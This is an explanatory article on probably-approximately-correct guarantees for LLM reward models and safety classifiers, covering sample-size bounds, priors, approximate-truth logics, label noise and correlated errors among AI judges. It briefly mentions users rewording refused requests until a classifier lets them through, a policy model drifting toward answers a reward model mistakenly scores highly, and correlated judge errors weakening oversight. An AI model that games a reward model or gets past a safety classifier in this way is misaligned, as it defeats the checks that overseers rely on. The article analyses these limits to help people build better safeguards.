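# Probabilistic guarantees that learned reward models and safety classifiers are approximately correct

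## What does a "probably approximately correct" guarantee say?

Developers train reward models and safety classifiers for use with large language models, the systems behind chatbots. A reward model scores a language model's answers, and training then shifts the language model toward answers with higher scores. A safety classifier (also called a guardrail or monitor) labels a prompt, an answer or an action as harmful or harmless, and the developer blocks or reviews whatever it flags. Developers fit both to a finite set of examples, so both can be wrong on anything outside that set. Under a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee, the model's error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ over the drawn sample. The idea dates from 1984 and belongs to computational learning theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much data and computing time a machine needs to learn.

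### A reward model and a safety classifier

To build a reward model, developers collect prompts, generate two answers to each, and have somebody pick the better one. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, uses the names "chosen" and "rejected" for the two answers; the judge may be a person, another language model or an automatic check. A typical recipe appears in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a paper on training reasoning models. The developers started from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a language model with 72 billion parameters, and put a linear predictor on top of its last hidden layer, so that the network outputs one number for each prompt and answer. They then trained it on human preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns two scores r₁ and r₂ into a probability:

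P(answer 1 preferred to answer 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

A lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of two points means 88%. Training adjusts the parameters to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

Only the difference between the two scores matters in this formula. Adding five points to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, warns against reading a raw score as an absolute utility. Correctness therefore applies to how the model orders two answers, not to a single score such as 7.2. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) defines accuracy as the probability that the learned reward and the target reward rank two answers alike, when the prompt and answers are drawn from a test distribution. The error is one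 minus that probability. *VRM* (2026), a paper that proposes a new kind of reward model, also counts wrongly ordered pairs, but it compares the model with the recorded preference instead of an underlying reward.

If an error means ranking two answers in the wrong order, a reward model is a yes/no classifier of pairs, and the theory of classifiers applies to it. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) uses this reduction in a proof. It converts a class of reward functions into a class of pairwise comparisons, with a third value for equally good answers, and applies PAC results to the comparisons.

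The safety classifier example uses the setting of *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), where the classifier judges a user's prompt together with the language model's response. The test set has 6,998 such pairs, of which about 249 (3.56%) are harmful. The classifiers in *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) are built in a fairly standard way. A transformer (the usual architecture of language models) reads the text, and a final layer outputs a score between 0 and 1. Text that scores above some threshold counts as harmful.

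*TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for guardrails, reports two error rates for such a classifier. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless content that the classifier flags, and the miss rate is the share of harmful content that it lets through. *Beyond Red-Teaming* sets one of its thresholds at the lowest score of any known harmful example, which brings the miss rate on the observed data to zero. But the developer cares about how the classifier will perform on text that nobody has written yet, and a PAC guarantee is one way to infer that from its performance on text already collected and labelled.

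### The definition, part by part

In *A Theory of the Learnable*, Valiant (1984) sought a definition of learning precise enough to prove which concepts a machine can learn in a feasible number of steps. The name "probably approximately correct" came later. He illustrates the statistical part with an urn that holds a very large number of marbles. If every marble is of a different type, a small sample reveals almost nothing about the rest. If there are only ten types, his formula shows that 2,921 draws are enough for the types in the sample to account for at least 99% of the marbles in the urn, with probability above 99%, whatever the proportions of the ten types. The sample can still fail in two ways: it may miss rare types that make up at most 1% of the marbles, or it may be so unrepresentative that it misses more, which happens less than 1% of the time.

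The modern definition has the same form. Inputs come from a distribution D, which gives each possible input its probability. For the safety classifier, D could be the traffic of prompts and responses on some service. The guarantee doesn't require anyone to know D, only that someone can draw inputs from it. The target f is the rule that gives every input its correct label. The sample S consists of m inputs, drawn independently from D, together with their correct labels. The hypothesis class H is the set of all classifiers that the training procedure could return, and the developer fixes it before looking at the sample. The error of a hypothesis h is the probability that h and f disagree on a new input drawn from D.

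A class H is then PAC learnable if there is a learning algorithm A and a sample size m(ε, δ) such that, for every ε and δ between 0 and 1, every distribution D and every target in H, a sample of at least that size gives

Pr[ error of A(S) ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

The required sample size may depend on ε, δ and H, but not on D or the target. This makes the definition attractive to someone with unfamiliar traffic, because the same number of examples is enough whatever the traffic looks like. Valiant also required the algorithm to run in polynomial time, but many later treatments omit this condition to study the amount of data on its own.

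People often confuse δ with ε, but δ concerns the draw of the sample. If a hundred teams follow the same recipe with δ = 0.05, each with its own fresh sample of the required size, then on average at least 95 of them will get a classifier whose error is at most ε. The rest drew an unrepresentative sample, perhaps one in which some common kind of harmful request didn't appear, and the guarantee doesn't limit their classifiers' error. A team that has only its own sample can't tell which group it is in.

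ε is an average over inputs. It applies to a random draw from D and to no prompt in particular. With the test set above, a "classifier" that labels every single pair harmless has an error of 3.56%, so it meets a requirement of ε = 0.05 without having learned anything. Even ε = 0.01 leaves room for about 70 mistakes in 6,998 pairs. If all 70 are misses, the classifier lets through 28% of the harmful pairs.

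The original definition was stricter on this point. Valiant let D run over the positive examples only, required that the learned program never accept a negative example, and bounded the share of positives that it failed to recognise. (He used one parameter h, with 1/h in place of both ε and δ, and remarked that two parameters would be more precise.) If "positive" means "harmful", this definition bounds the miss rate and allows no false alarms. For problems where that is too strict, he suggested a second distribution over the negatives with its own bound. The usual textbook version combines both kinds of error into one rate under one distribution, which is simpler but much weaker when harm is rare.

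### Counting examples when one hypothesis is perfect

The simplest case is a class with finitely many hypotheses. Suppose a developer has twenty crude detectors, such as one for the names of explosives and one for drug dosages, and a classifier flags a pair when any of its switched-on detectors fires. Each detector is on or off, so there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible classifiers. Suppose also that one of them agrees with the target on every input, which learning theorists call the realizable case. The training procedure returns any classifier that makes no mistakes on the sample. At least one such classifier exists, because the one that always agrees with the target makes no mistakes on any sample.

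A classifier is bad if its error is above ε. A single bad classifier labels one random example correctly with probability below 1 − ε. Because the examples are independent, it labels all m correctly with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). For ε = 0.01 and m = 1,000, (1 − ε)^m is about 1 in 23,000. But there may be a million bad classifiers, and the bound e^(−εm) would then allow about 45 of them, on average, to label all 1,000 examples correctly.

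So the number of candidates has to come in. The probability that at least one bad classifier gets through is no larger than the sum of the individual probabilities (the union bound), and there are at most |H| bad classifiers, where |H| is the size of the class. That makes it at most |H| e^(−εm). The training procedure can only return a bad classifier if some bad classifier got through. Require this quantity to be at most δ, take logarithms, and solve for m:

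m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

For |H| = 2^20, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, ln|H| is 13.86 and ln(1/δ) is 3.00. Dividing their sum by 0.01 gives 1,686 labelled examples. The formula includes neither the distribution nor the perfect classifier, as van Erven (2026) stresses in *Machine Learning Theory 2026 Lecture 2*.

Extra confidence takes little extra data here. To cut δ by a factor of a hundred, from 5% to 0.05%, the developer needs only 461 more examples. Adding a twenty-first detector doubles the class and requires 69 more. Accuracy takes more data, since cutting the error by a factor of ten requires ten times as many examples. A million hypotheses is also a tiny class. Counting hypotheses the same way for a network with billions of parameters gives a sample size that nobody could collect, so bounds for large neural networks need a better method.

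### When no hypothesis is perfect

Few people who build a safety classifier can assume that the hypothesis class contains a perfect one. Twenty detectors will not capture everything people mean by harm, and two annotators may give the same text different labels. Agnostic PAC learning drops this assumption. D is now a distribution over inputs paired with labels, and the error of a hypothesis is the probability that it disagrees with the label drawn with the input.

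The elimination argument breaks down at this point, because every hypothesis may make some mistakes on the sample. The developer has to measure instead. Call the share of mistakes on the sample the measured error, and the probability of a mistake under D the true error. For one hypothesis, fixed in advance, the measured error is an average of m independent zeros and ones, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average strays from its expected value: the probability of a gap larger than ε is at most 2e^(−2mε²). Add this up over the whole class, again by the union bound, and require 2|H|e^(−2mε²) to be at most δ. The result is

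m ≥ (1/(2ε²))(ln|H| + ln(2/δ))

With a sample of this size, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that measured and true error differ by at most ε for every hypothesis in the class at once. The developer can therefore choose a hypothesis after seeing all the results and still trust its measured error to within ε. If the chosen hypothesis gets 4% of the sample wrong and ε is 0.01, its true error is between 3% and 5%.

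For the same class, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 87,800 examples, 52 times as many as before. The table compares the two for other values of ε.

| ε | Examples if one hypothesis is perfect | Examples if none need be |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | about 340 | about 3,510 |
| 0.01 | about 1,690 | about 87,800 |
| 0.001 | about 16,900 | about 8.8 million |

Almost all of the gap comes from having ε² in place of ε. If a perfect classifier exists, one mistake is enough to rule out a candidate, and a candidate with 1% error makes its first mistake after a hundred examples on average. Without a perfect classifier, the developer has to distinguish a candidate that errs 10% of the time from one that errs 11% of the time. On 1,690 examples, the first makes about 169 mistakes and the second about 186. Chance moves each count by a dozen or so in a typical sample, so the worse candidate will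 often make fewer mistakes, especially with a million candidates to compare. On 87,800 examples, the counts are about 8,780 and 9,660, and chance moves them by around 90. The noise in a measured error rate shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so measuring the rate ten times more precisely takes a hundred times as much data.

A better proof would not close the gap, because the lower bounds in *PAC Learning; No Free Lunch* (Sutherland, 2025) hold for every learning algorithm. In the worst case, the error falls no faster than in proportion to 1/m when a perfect hypothesis exists, and the excess error over the best hypothesis falls no faster than in proportion to 1/√m when none does.

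"Correct" also has a different meaning in agnostic learning, where, as Sutherland puts it, it means the best possible loss in H. The hypothesis with the lowest measured error has a true error within 2ε of the best in the class (reducing that gap to ε takes four times the data, about 351,000 examples in the running case). But the best in the class may be poor. If no combination of the twenty detectors gets below 30% error, an agnostic learner that returns a classifier with 30.5% error has succeeded by this definition, although its measured error will at least be visibly high.

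The obvious remedy is a richer class, and for a finite class the required sample size grows only logarithmically with the number of rules. But if H contains every possible labelling rule, so that it surely contains the target, the no-free-lunch theorem shows that learning becomes impossible. In the version that van Erven teaches, for any learning algorithm and any sample size m up to half the number of possible inputs, there is a distribution, with a perfect labelling rule, on which the algorithm's error is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. The proof takes 2m equally likely inputs and labels them by coin flips. The sample covers at most half of them, and the algorithm can only guess on the rest, so its average error is at least 1/4, and some particular labelling must be at least that bad. Sutherland rejects readings of this theorem that call all of science into question. Real-world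 labels are not coin flips, and some hypothesis classes do work better than others in practice. Still, anyone who claims a PAC guarantee has chosen H, and that choice is a bet about the target that the sample size formula cannot justify.

### What the formulas take for granted

Both formulas count disagreement with the labels, so they are only as reliable as the labels. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that preference data are not ground truth, since two reasonable annotators may disagree and a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. A reward model could then reproduce the labellers' choices almost perfectly and still give high scores to confident errors. Safety labels can be unreliable too. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports that a substantial share of its safety classifier's apparent mistakes came from ambiguous or arguably wrong labels. It concludes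 that the classifier's true false-alarm rate is lower than the benchmark scores indicate, which may be right, though the developers were judging the disputed cases of their own model. Definitions of harm can also differ. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, existing classifiers did poorly without further training because they had been trained for other label definitions and several were built to flag prompts alone. Training on the new labels improved all the classifiers.

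Both formulas also assume that the sample comes from D, the same distribution over which the error is measured. A developer who samples English-language traffic from last spring gets a guarantee only for inputs with that distribution. If the developer then uses the classifier on other languages or in a new product, the input distribution changes and neither formula applies, however large the sample was.

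Finally, the guarantee requires that the inputs not depend on how the model behaves. The lecture notes *Theoretical Machine Learning* list this requirement among the drawbacks of the PAC model, which relies on a sampling process that is oblivious rather than adversarial. A user breaks this assumption by rewording a refused request until the classifier lets it through. Training a language model against a reward model also breaks it, because the language model's answers shift toward whatever the reward model scores highly, including answers it scores highly by mistake.

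## Does such a guarantee mean that the model is probably close to the truth?

A "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee doesn't establish how probable it is that a particular classifier is close to the truth, although its name suggests that it does. That probability depends on a prior, which is a probability for each possible truth before any data come in, and a PAC guarantee needs no prior. Philosophers of science use the term "probable approximate truth" for the probability, given the evidence, that the truth lies within a stated distance of a hypothesis. Ilkka Niiniluoto, who developed this notion, has remarked that it can explicate PAC learning. It fits "approximately" well, but it fits "probably" only if somebody supplies a prior.

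### Closeness to the truth

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) uses the number of planets as an example. There are eight, so someone who says nine is wrong, but much closer to the truth than someone who says nine billion. The claim that there are zero or more planets is certainly true but far from the whole truth, so closeness to the truth is different from probability.

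Karl Popper proposed the first definition of closeness to the truth in the 1960s. By his definition, a theory moves closer to the truth if it gains true consequences without gaining false ones, or loses false ones without losing true ones. In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that, by this standard, no false theory is closer to the truth than another false theory. If a theory has a false consequence f and someone adds a true consequence a, the new theory also implies "a and f", which is false and which the old theory did not imply.

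Later definitions use distance from the truth. Niiniluoto (2018), in *Explanation by Idealized Theories*, calls a law approximately true if it is close enough to the true law, and a theory truthlike if it is close to the complete truth about some domain. One of his examples is the ideal gas law, pV = RT. It ignores the size of molecules and the attraction between them, so it is strictly false for real gases, but at large volumes it nearly agrees with van der Waals' law, which includes both. A classifier labels every input, so it already amounts to a complete theory of the target. For classifiers, approximate truth and truthlikeness therefore both mean a small distance from the target.

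Nobody can compute that distance directly without knowing the target's labels on unseen inputs. Niiniluoto (2021), in *Approaching probabilistic laws*, handles the problem by giving every possible truth C₁, C₂, … a probability on the evidence E. The expected truthlikeness of a hypothesis H is its average closeness to these candidates:

ver(H/E) = Σ P(Cᵢ/E) · Tr(H, Cᵢ)

Tr is 1 if H is exactly the truth, and lower the further away H is. Probable approximate truth uses the same probabilities but adds up only those of the candidates near H:

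PA(H/E) = Σ P(Cᵢ/E), over every Cᵢ within distance ε of H

Two classifiers can have the same expected error but different values of PA, the probability that the error is at most ε. Suppose classifier A has a 90% chance of being perfect and a 10% chance of having a 50% error rate, while classifier B is certain to have a 5% error rate. Both have an expected error of 5%, but for ε = 0.01, PA is 0.9 for A and 0 for B. A PAC guarantee resembles PA because it also sets a tolerance and gives a probability of meeting it.

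A hypothesis can have a high PA even when it is known to be false. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 random decisions of a classifier and find three mistakes. The hypothesis that the classifier always agrees with the target now has probability zero. To estimate its error, we can use Niiniluoto's treatment of an unknown success rate. He starts from a flat prior, in which every rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After s successes in n trials, the expected rate is (s + 1)/(n + 2). If we count mistakes as "successes", the expected error is 4/1,002, or 0.4%, and the probability that the error is at most 1% is about 99%. So the refuted hypothesis has a PA of about 0.99 for ε = 0.01. In *Successful science without miracles*, Niiniluoto makes the same point about expected truthlikeness, which can be high when the probability of truth is zero.

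### Confidence before the test, probability after it

In a PAC guarantee, the target is fixed and 1 − δ is a probability over random draws of the sample. The probability in PA instead describes uncertainty about the target, given the sample the developer has. These two probabilities can be very different.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 candidate classifiers are good, meaning that their error is below 1%, and the rest are bad. A test passes every good candidate and 5% of the bad ones. (If the good ones are perfect and the bad ones err on exactly 1% of inputs, one such test is to require correct answers on all of 299 random examples, since 0.99^299 is just under 0.05.) All 100 good candidates pass, and so do 495 of the 9,900 bad ones, so only about 17% of the 595 that pass are good.

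The test has 95% confidence in the usual sense and, as expected, wrongly passed fewer than 5% of the 10,000 candidates. But those errors are all among the candidates that passed, which are the ones a developer would deploy.

One could object that this tests single classifiers, whereas a PAC guarantee covers a whole training procedure. The objection is partly right. The guarantee holds for every target in the class, so it also holds on average over any prior on those targets. Under such a prior, the probability that the returned classifier is good, averaged over possible samples, is at least 1 − δ. That probability therefore can't be below 1 − δ for every sample, but it can be far below for a few. With δ = 0.05, up to 6% of samples could leave the developer with a classifier that has only a 17% chance of being good. The pool shows the same pattern, since about 6% of its candidates pass.

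The counting formula for a finite class also contains something that behaves like a prior. Suppose that exactly one of the 2^20 combinations of detectors in the earlier example is perfect, that all the others err on 1% of inputs, and that every combination is equally likely to be the perfect one. By Bayes' theorem, a combination has a 95% chance of being the perfect one once it has labelled 1,673 examples without a mistake. The PAC formula asked for 1,686. The figures nearly agree because the term ln|H| in the formula does the work that long prior odds do in Bayes' theorem. The agreement depends on the equal probabilities, however, and the PAC formula holds without them. (PAC-Bayes bounds contain an explicit prior, but they hold whether or not anyone believes it.)

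### Wrong on every rare input

PAC error is also only one way to measure a model's distance from the truth. It weights each disagreement by how often the input occurs, so a classifier that labeled every input harmless could meet ε = 0.05 in the earlier example.

Suppose a service receives 100 kinds of request, ten of which together make up only 0.5% of traffic. A classifier that mislabels every request of those ten kinds, and nothing else, has an error of 0.5%, which is within ε = 0.01. The Clifford measure, one of the distances Niiniluoto discusses, counts categories and ignores how common they are. By that measure, the same classifier is wrong about 10% of the categories.

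His example is the sentence "All swans are white". If about 95% of swans are white, the sentence is close to the truth about proportions. It does worse if the investigator also wants to know which kinds of bird exist, because it denies that there are black swans. Other measures consider how far off a mistake is, so "All ravens are grey" comes out closer to the truth than "All ravens are white". A safety team might similarly want a measure that counts a missed recipe for a nerve agent as a far larger error than a missed insult.

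This difference is easier to repair than the one about "probably". PA works with any distance, including PAC error, and a developer can set a separate limit for each rare category. But a random sample of 1,000 requests to this service would contain about five from all ten rare categories combined, so someone would have to collect more of them deliberately.

### Logics of approximate truth

"The classifier labels every prompt correctly" is a universal sentence, and in ordinary logic a single exception makes it false. Some logicians have used PAC ideas to define a weaker kind of truth for such sentences.

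Osherson, Stob and Weinstein (1989), in *On Approximate Truth*, call a sentence approximately true in one structure if it is true in another structure that approximates the first. Osherson and Weinstein (1992), in *On the Automated Discovery of Scientific Theories*, illustrate this with a company looking for minerals on a strip of land. The hypothesis that there is igneous rock on top wherever there is a lode near the surface may be false of the real strip but true of a very similar fictitious one. To measure similarity, Osherson and Weinstein define the distance between two points as the probability that a randomly drawn drilling site falls between them. The boundaries of lodes and rock may be in different places on the fictitious strip, but each of its points must match some real point within distance b. A sentence is b-true if it is true of at least one such fictitious strip.

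In their example, the strip has ten regions, the hypothesis is 0.01-true, and the region containing the randomly drawn site has no igneous rock. They conclude that the claim "this whole region is lode" is false with a probability of at least 0.80. This is because a region that is all lode and has no rock would contradict the hypothesis, even in the fictitious strip, unless its probability were 2% or less, and ten such regions have a total probability of at most 20%. But as with the classifier test, the 80% applies before anyone draws a site. If the only regions without rock happen to be small ones that are all lode, then finding no rock makes it certain that the region is all lode.

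On the inductive side, Osherson and colleagues describe an algorithm that draws random points, queries which predicates apply to them, and reports whether a sentence is b-true with a reliability of at least 1 − c. The number of queries grows only polynomially in 1/b and 1/c. The method works in structures with a continuous domain, for sentences in which no predicate occurs both positively and negatively. On the deductive side, however, they prove that no program could list all the theorems of their logic.

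*Probabilistic Logic and Induction* (Terwijn, 2005) presents a logic that is closer to the case of a classifier. It keeps the ordinary language of logic but changes the meaning of "for all", because no sample can prove a universal claim. A universal sentence holds in this logic if its exceptions have a total probability of at most ε. A classifier then has a PAC error of at most ε exactly when "every input gets the correct label" holds in this logic. "There is" keeps its ordinary meaning, because one example is enough to prove that something exists.

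As a result, a sentence and its negation can both hold. If a classifier has an error of 0.1% and ε is 0.01, then "every input gets the correct label" and "some input gets a wrong label" both count as true. Claims can also each be approximately true without being approximately true together. Terwijn's example has three universal claims: everything is R, everything is Q, and a thing is R exactly when it is not Q. Together they are contradictory, but all three can hold once ε reaches one third, because each can fail on a different third of cases. Anyone who combines several claims about a classifier, each true "up to ε", therefore has to add up the exceptions.

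Terwijn proves that one algorithm can PAC-learn any sentence with n quantifiers from a sample of size

((1/ε) ln(n/δ))^n

Learning a sentence here means reporting that it holds or that its negation holds, and being correct with probability at least 1 − δ. When both hold, either report counts as correct. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, learning a sentence with one quantifier takes about 300 examples, and learning a sentence with two, such as "for every prompt there is a rewording that the classifier lets through", takes about 136,000. Both logics give "approximately true" an exact meaning, but "probably" still refers to the reliability of the sampling procedure, as it did for Valiant.

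### Where would the prior come from?

The 17% in the classifier example depends on the assumption that 1 in 100 candidates is good. With a prior of 1 in 2, the same test result gives 95%, and with 1 in 10,000 it gives 0.2%. Frequentists question where any of these priors could come from, since a training run produces one network, which nobody drew from a population of classifiers. They therefore evaluate the method by how often it gets things right and don't assign a probability to the single case. Niiniluoto traces this approach to the philosopher Charles Peirce, and it still has defenders. *Unified Inductive Logic* (Lin, 2024) develops a Peircean alternative to Rudolf Carnap's traditional inductive logic and uses it to unify formal learning theory, statistics and supervised learning.

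Bayesians can answer that the developer has to decide about the single case anyway. *Hume's Problem*, by Howson, sets out David Hume's argument that nothing follows about a hypothesis's truth, or even its probable truth, from the number of tests it passes. A developer who treats a passed test with 95% confidence as a 95% chance that the classifier is good has therefore added an assumption, which in the example is a prior of about 1 in 2. It would be better to state that prior so that others can object to it.

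*Bayesian Statistical Inference and Approximate Truth* (Vassend, 2016) raises a further difficulty. The Bayesian probability of a hypothesis is supposed to be the probability that it is true, but statisticians often work with hypotheses they know are false. Vassend concludes that Bayesianism can accommodate the idea that one hypothesis is closer to the truth than another, but hardly the idea that a hypothesis is approximately true in an absolute sense. PA needs the absolute idea. Niiniluoto (2021), replying to Vassend's later work on the problem in *Vassend on Verisimilitude and Counterfactual Probabilities*, maintains that the tools for combining closeness to the truth with Bayesian probabilities already exist. For a classifier, a simple way around the problem is to put the prior on the error rate, as in the example with three mistakes, so that nobody has to suppose that any classifier is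 exactly right.

The prior also matters less as data accumulate. Kuipers's *Approaching probabilistic and deterministic nomic truths in an inductive probabilistic way* analyses Carnap's rule for estimating a probability, which takes a weighted average of the observed frequency and an initial value. After n observations, the frequency has weight n/(n + λ), where λ is a constant the user chooses, so the initial value counts for less as n grows.

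How much data it takes to outweigh a prior depends on how strong the prior is. Suppose a sceptical reviewer expects an error rate of 10% and holds that view as firmly as if it rested on 100 earlier observations. After three mistakes in 1,000 decisions, the reviewer's prior gives a probability of about 31% that the error rate is at most 1%, compared with 99% under the flat prior. After 30 mistakes in 10,000 decisions, both priors give a probability very close to 1.

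For rare kinds of request, nobody has 10,000 decisions, so the estimated error depends mostly on the prior. If the classifier correctly labels all five of the rare requests in the sample, the flat prior gives an expected error of one in seven on such requests, while the reviewer's estimate falls only from 10% to 9.5%.

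## What is the correct answer that the error is measured against?

A guarantee for a safety classifier or a reward model covers only the model's agreement with one source of labels. Those labels can be wrong, so what the guarantee implies about actual harm, or about which answer is better, depends on how accurate they are.

### A written policy and the people who apply it

For a safety classifier, the correct answer usually starts as a written policy. The guardrail in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), from Astroware AI, is based on a "constitution" of 46 policies with 2,940 subcategories. For every harmful subcategory, the developers generated harmful prompts and harmless counterparts that keep the topic and vocabulary but change the intent.

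More often, people read each item and decide how the policy applies. For *Aegis2.0* (2025), a safety dataset, 12 annotators labelled whole dialogues, with at least three annotations for each. They agreed about 74% of the time. If they judged a dialogue unsafe, a jury of language models then classified the response as harmful or not, since it might have been a refusal. So the "correct" label for a response can come partly from people and partly from models.

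*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) sorts the reasons annotators disagree into three groups. Some annotators misread the task, for instance by labelling the whole conversation when the instructions asked only about the response. Some policies are ambiguous, such as a ban on "offensive language" that doesn't say whether a teacher may quote it. Annotators also disagree about what is harmful. If annotators misread the task, there is a right answer that better training would recover. If the wording is ambiguous, there is no right answer until somebody rewrites the policy, and if annotators' values differ, there may be several. Majority voting, the usual remedy, handles all three cases the same way.

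Annotators disagree most about hard prompts. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) had people relabel prompts from the safety dataset WildGuardMix on which a trained classifier was unsure, predicting a 35% to 65% probability of harm. The new labels matched the old ones on 72% of prompts. Cohen's kappa between the new annotators was 0.55, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Because the prompts were chosen for difficulty, the 28% mismatch isn't the error rate of the whole dataset, but classifiers also differ most on these prompts.

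### How far wrong labels can mislead

Suppose the labels are wrong on a share η of inputs drawn from D. Let e be the classifier's true error, m its measured disagreement with the labels, and b the share of inputs on which classifier and label are both wrong. With only two possible labels, a classifier and a label that are both wrong agree with each other. They disagree exactly when one of them is wrong and the other is right, so

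m = e + η − 2b

Since b is between 0 and η, the measured error m and the true error e differ by at most η. The difference can be that large in either direction. If 1% of labels are wrong, a perfect classifier has a measured error of 1%, while a classifier that reproduces every label has a measured error of zero and a true error of 1%.

Without further assumptions, the best upper limit on the true error e is m + η, where m is the error measured against the labels and η is the fraction of labels that are wrong. If 1% of the labels are wrong, this limit is never below 1%, so the labels cannot be used to certify an error of 0.1%. A larger sample makes the estimate of m more precise but does not reduce the gap between m and e.

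The problem is worse when harm is rare. In the earlier test set, 249 of the 6,998 pairs are labeled "harmful", and a 1% label error is about 70 pairs. If all 70 are harmful pairs that the annotators marked harmless, the set actually contains 319 harmful pairs. A classifier that matches every label then has a measured miss rate of zero but a true miss rate of 22%.

### Random mistakes with a known rate

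The limit is less severe if the labelling mistakes are random, meaning that each label flips with probability η whatever the input and whatever the classifier does. Then b = ηe, and the equation can be solved for the true error:

e = (m − η) / (1 − 2η)

With η = 1% and m = 1.2%, the true error is about 0.2%, well below the error rate of the labels. But this estimate is very sensitive to η. If 1.1% of the labels are wrong, the true error is only 0.1%. At η = 50%, the labels are coin flips and the formula divides by zero.

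Often the two kinds of mistake have different rates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use an older correction from medical screening for language models that judge answers. If a judge accepts a share q₁ of correct answers and rejects a share q₀ of incorrect ones, and p is the share it accepts overall, then the true share of correct answers is

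(p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

For a judge with q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, a raw score of 60% corresponds to a true score of 50%. Lee and colleagues estimate q₀ and q₁ from a calibration set with human labels, and their confidence interval includes the uncertainty in those estimates. They treat the human labels as ground truth, so the method corrects for the judge's errors relative to those labels but not for errors in the labels themselves.

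*Peer Loss Functions* (2019) describes a similar correction for training, which Natarajan and colleagues published in 2013. Suppose 10% of labels flip at random. The usual rule gives a prediction a loss of 0 if it matches its label and 1 if it doesn't. The corrected rule changes these to −0.125 and 1.125. A truly correct prediction then has an average loss of 0.9 × (−0.125) + 0.1 × 1.125 = 0, and a truly wrong one has an average loss of 1, as if the labels were clean. Such methods require knowing the noise rates, which *Peer Loss Functions* calls their bottleneck.

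If label noise depends on the input, correcting for it requires the noise rate at each input, as *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) explains. The noise in safety labels appears to depend on the input. In the relabelling by Ferrao and colleagues, disagreements with the old labels were concentrated among adversarial prompts, in which a story or role hides the purpose of the request. A single noise rate for the whole dataset would be too low for these prompts and too high for plain ones.

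### Mistakes that classifier and labeller share

Suppose the annotators consistently overlook one kind of request, such as a request for weapon instructions inside a story. A classifier that learns from their labels will probably overlook it too. If it repeats all their mistakes, b equals η, and the measured error is η lower than the true error.

If annotators label some harmful requests as harmless, more data from the same annotators cannot reveal the mistake. The inputs and labels would have exactly the same distribution if those requests really were harmless, so no algorithm can tell the two cases apart at any sample size. Distinguishing them requires information from another source, such as a chemist who knows whether a given set of instructions would work.

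Reviewing the classifier's apparent errors doesn't solve the problem either. Astroware reports in *HaloGuard 1.0* that most of the harmful prompts its guardrail seemed to miss were mislabelled, and *GLiGuard* reports much the same for its own guardrail. This is plausible, given how often labels change on hard prompts. But a review of disagreements can find only the label errors that count against the classifier. It misses cases where the classifier and the label are both wrong, because there they agree.

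A second model is not a fully independent check, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and finds that harder questions explain little of this trend.

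Recent models also tend to make the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in pairs from RewardBench, a reward-model benchmark. Each model was right on 91–93% of pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

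When one judge supplies the labels used to test another, mistakes they share lower the measured error. Suppose each judge is wrong on 8% of pairs. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.64% of pairs. At 7.7 times that rate, both are wrong on about 4.9%. The measured error is then 8% + 8% − 2 × 4.9%, or about 6%, although the true error is 8%. Correcting for random noise makes the estimate worse, giving an error rate of about −2%.

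Adding judges to a panel helps less when their errors are correlated. For n judges with average error correlation ρ, Hossain and colleagues compute an effective number of independent judges, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). Ten smaller open-weight judges with ρ = 0.21 are equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Adding different kinds of judge works better, because frontier and open-weight judges had an error correlation of only 0.07 with each other. But *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and a different kind of judge model, and could not determine whether shared training, literal reading or disagreement among the human raters caused them.

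Some of the shared "errors" in these studies may be correct answers to wrongly labelled questions. Three good judges that all reject a bad label would count as making the same error. Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of the reference labels at random and saw little change in correlation, but they tested this on the open-weight panel, which makes so many errors of its own that they would hide the effect. A few bad labels distort the measured correlation much more when judges are 92% accurate.

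### What comparisons reveal about a reward

A reward model has the same problem with its labels and a further one, because its target is a score that nobody observes. For a prompt x and answers A and B, the Bradley–Terry formula from the first section is a logistic function of the difference in reward:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, A) − r(x, B))))

Inverting the Bradley–Terry model gives r(x, A) − r(x, B) = ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of choosing A over B. If people choose A 80% of the time, A's reward is higher than B's by ln 4, or about 1.39.

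The exact choice probabilities determine the difference in score between any two answers to the same prompt, provided that a chain of comparisons connects them. They do not determine the scores themselves, because adding a constant to every score for a prompt leaves the probabilities unchanged, and this constant can differ between prompts. A score of 2 for an answer to a cooking question is therefore not comparable with a score of 2 for an answer to a question about poisons, and comparison data cannot justify a rule such as "block every answer that scores below −1".

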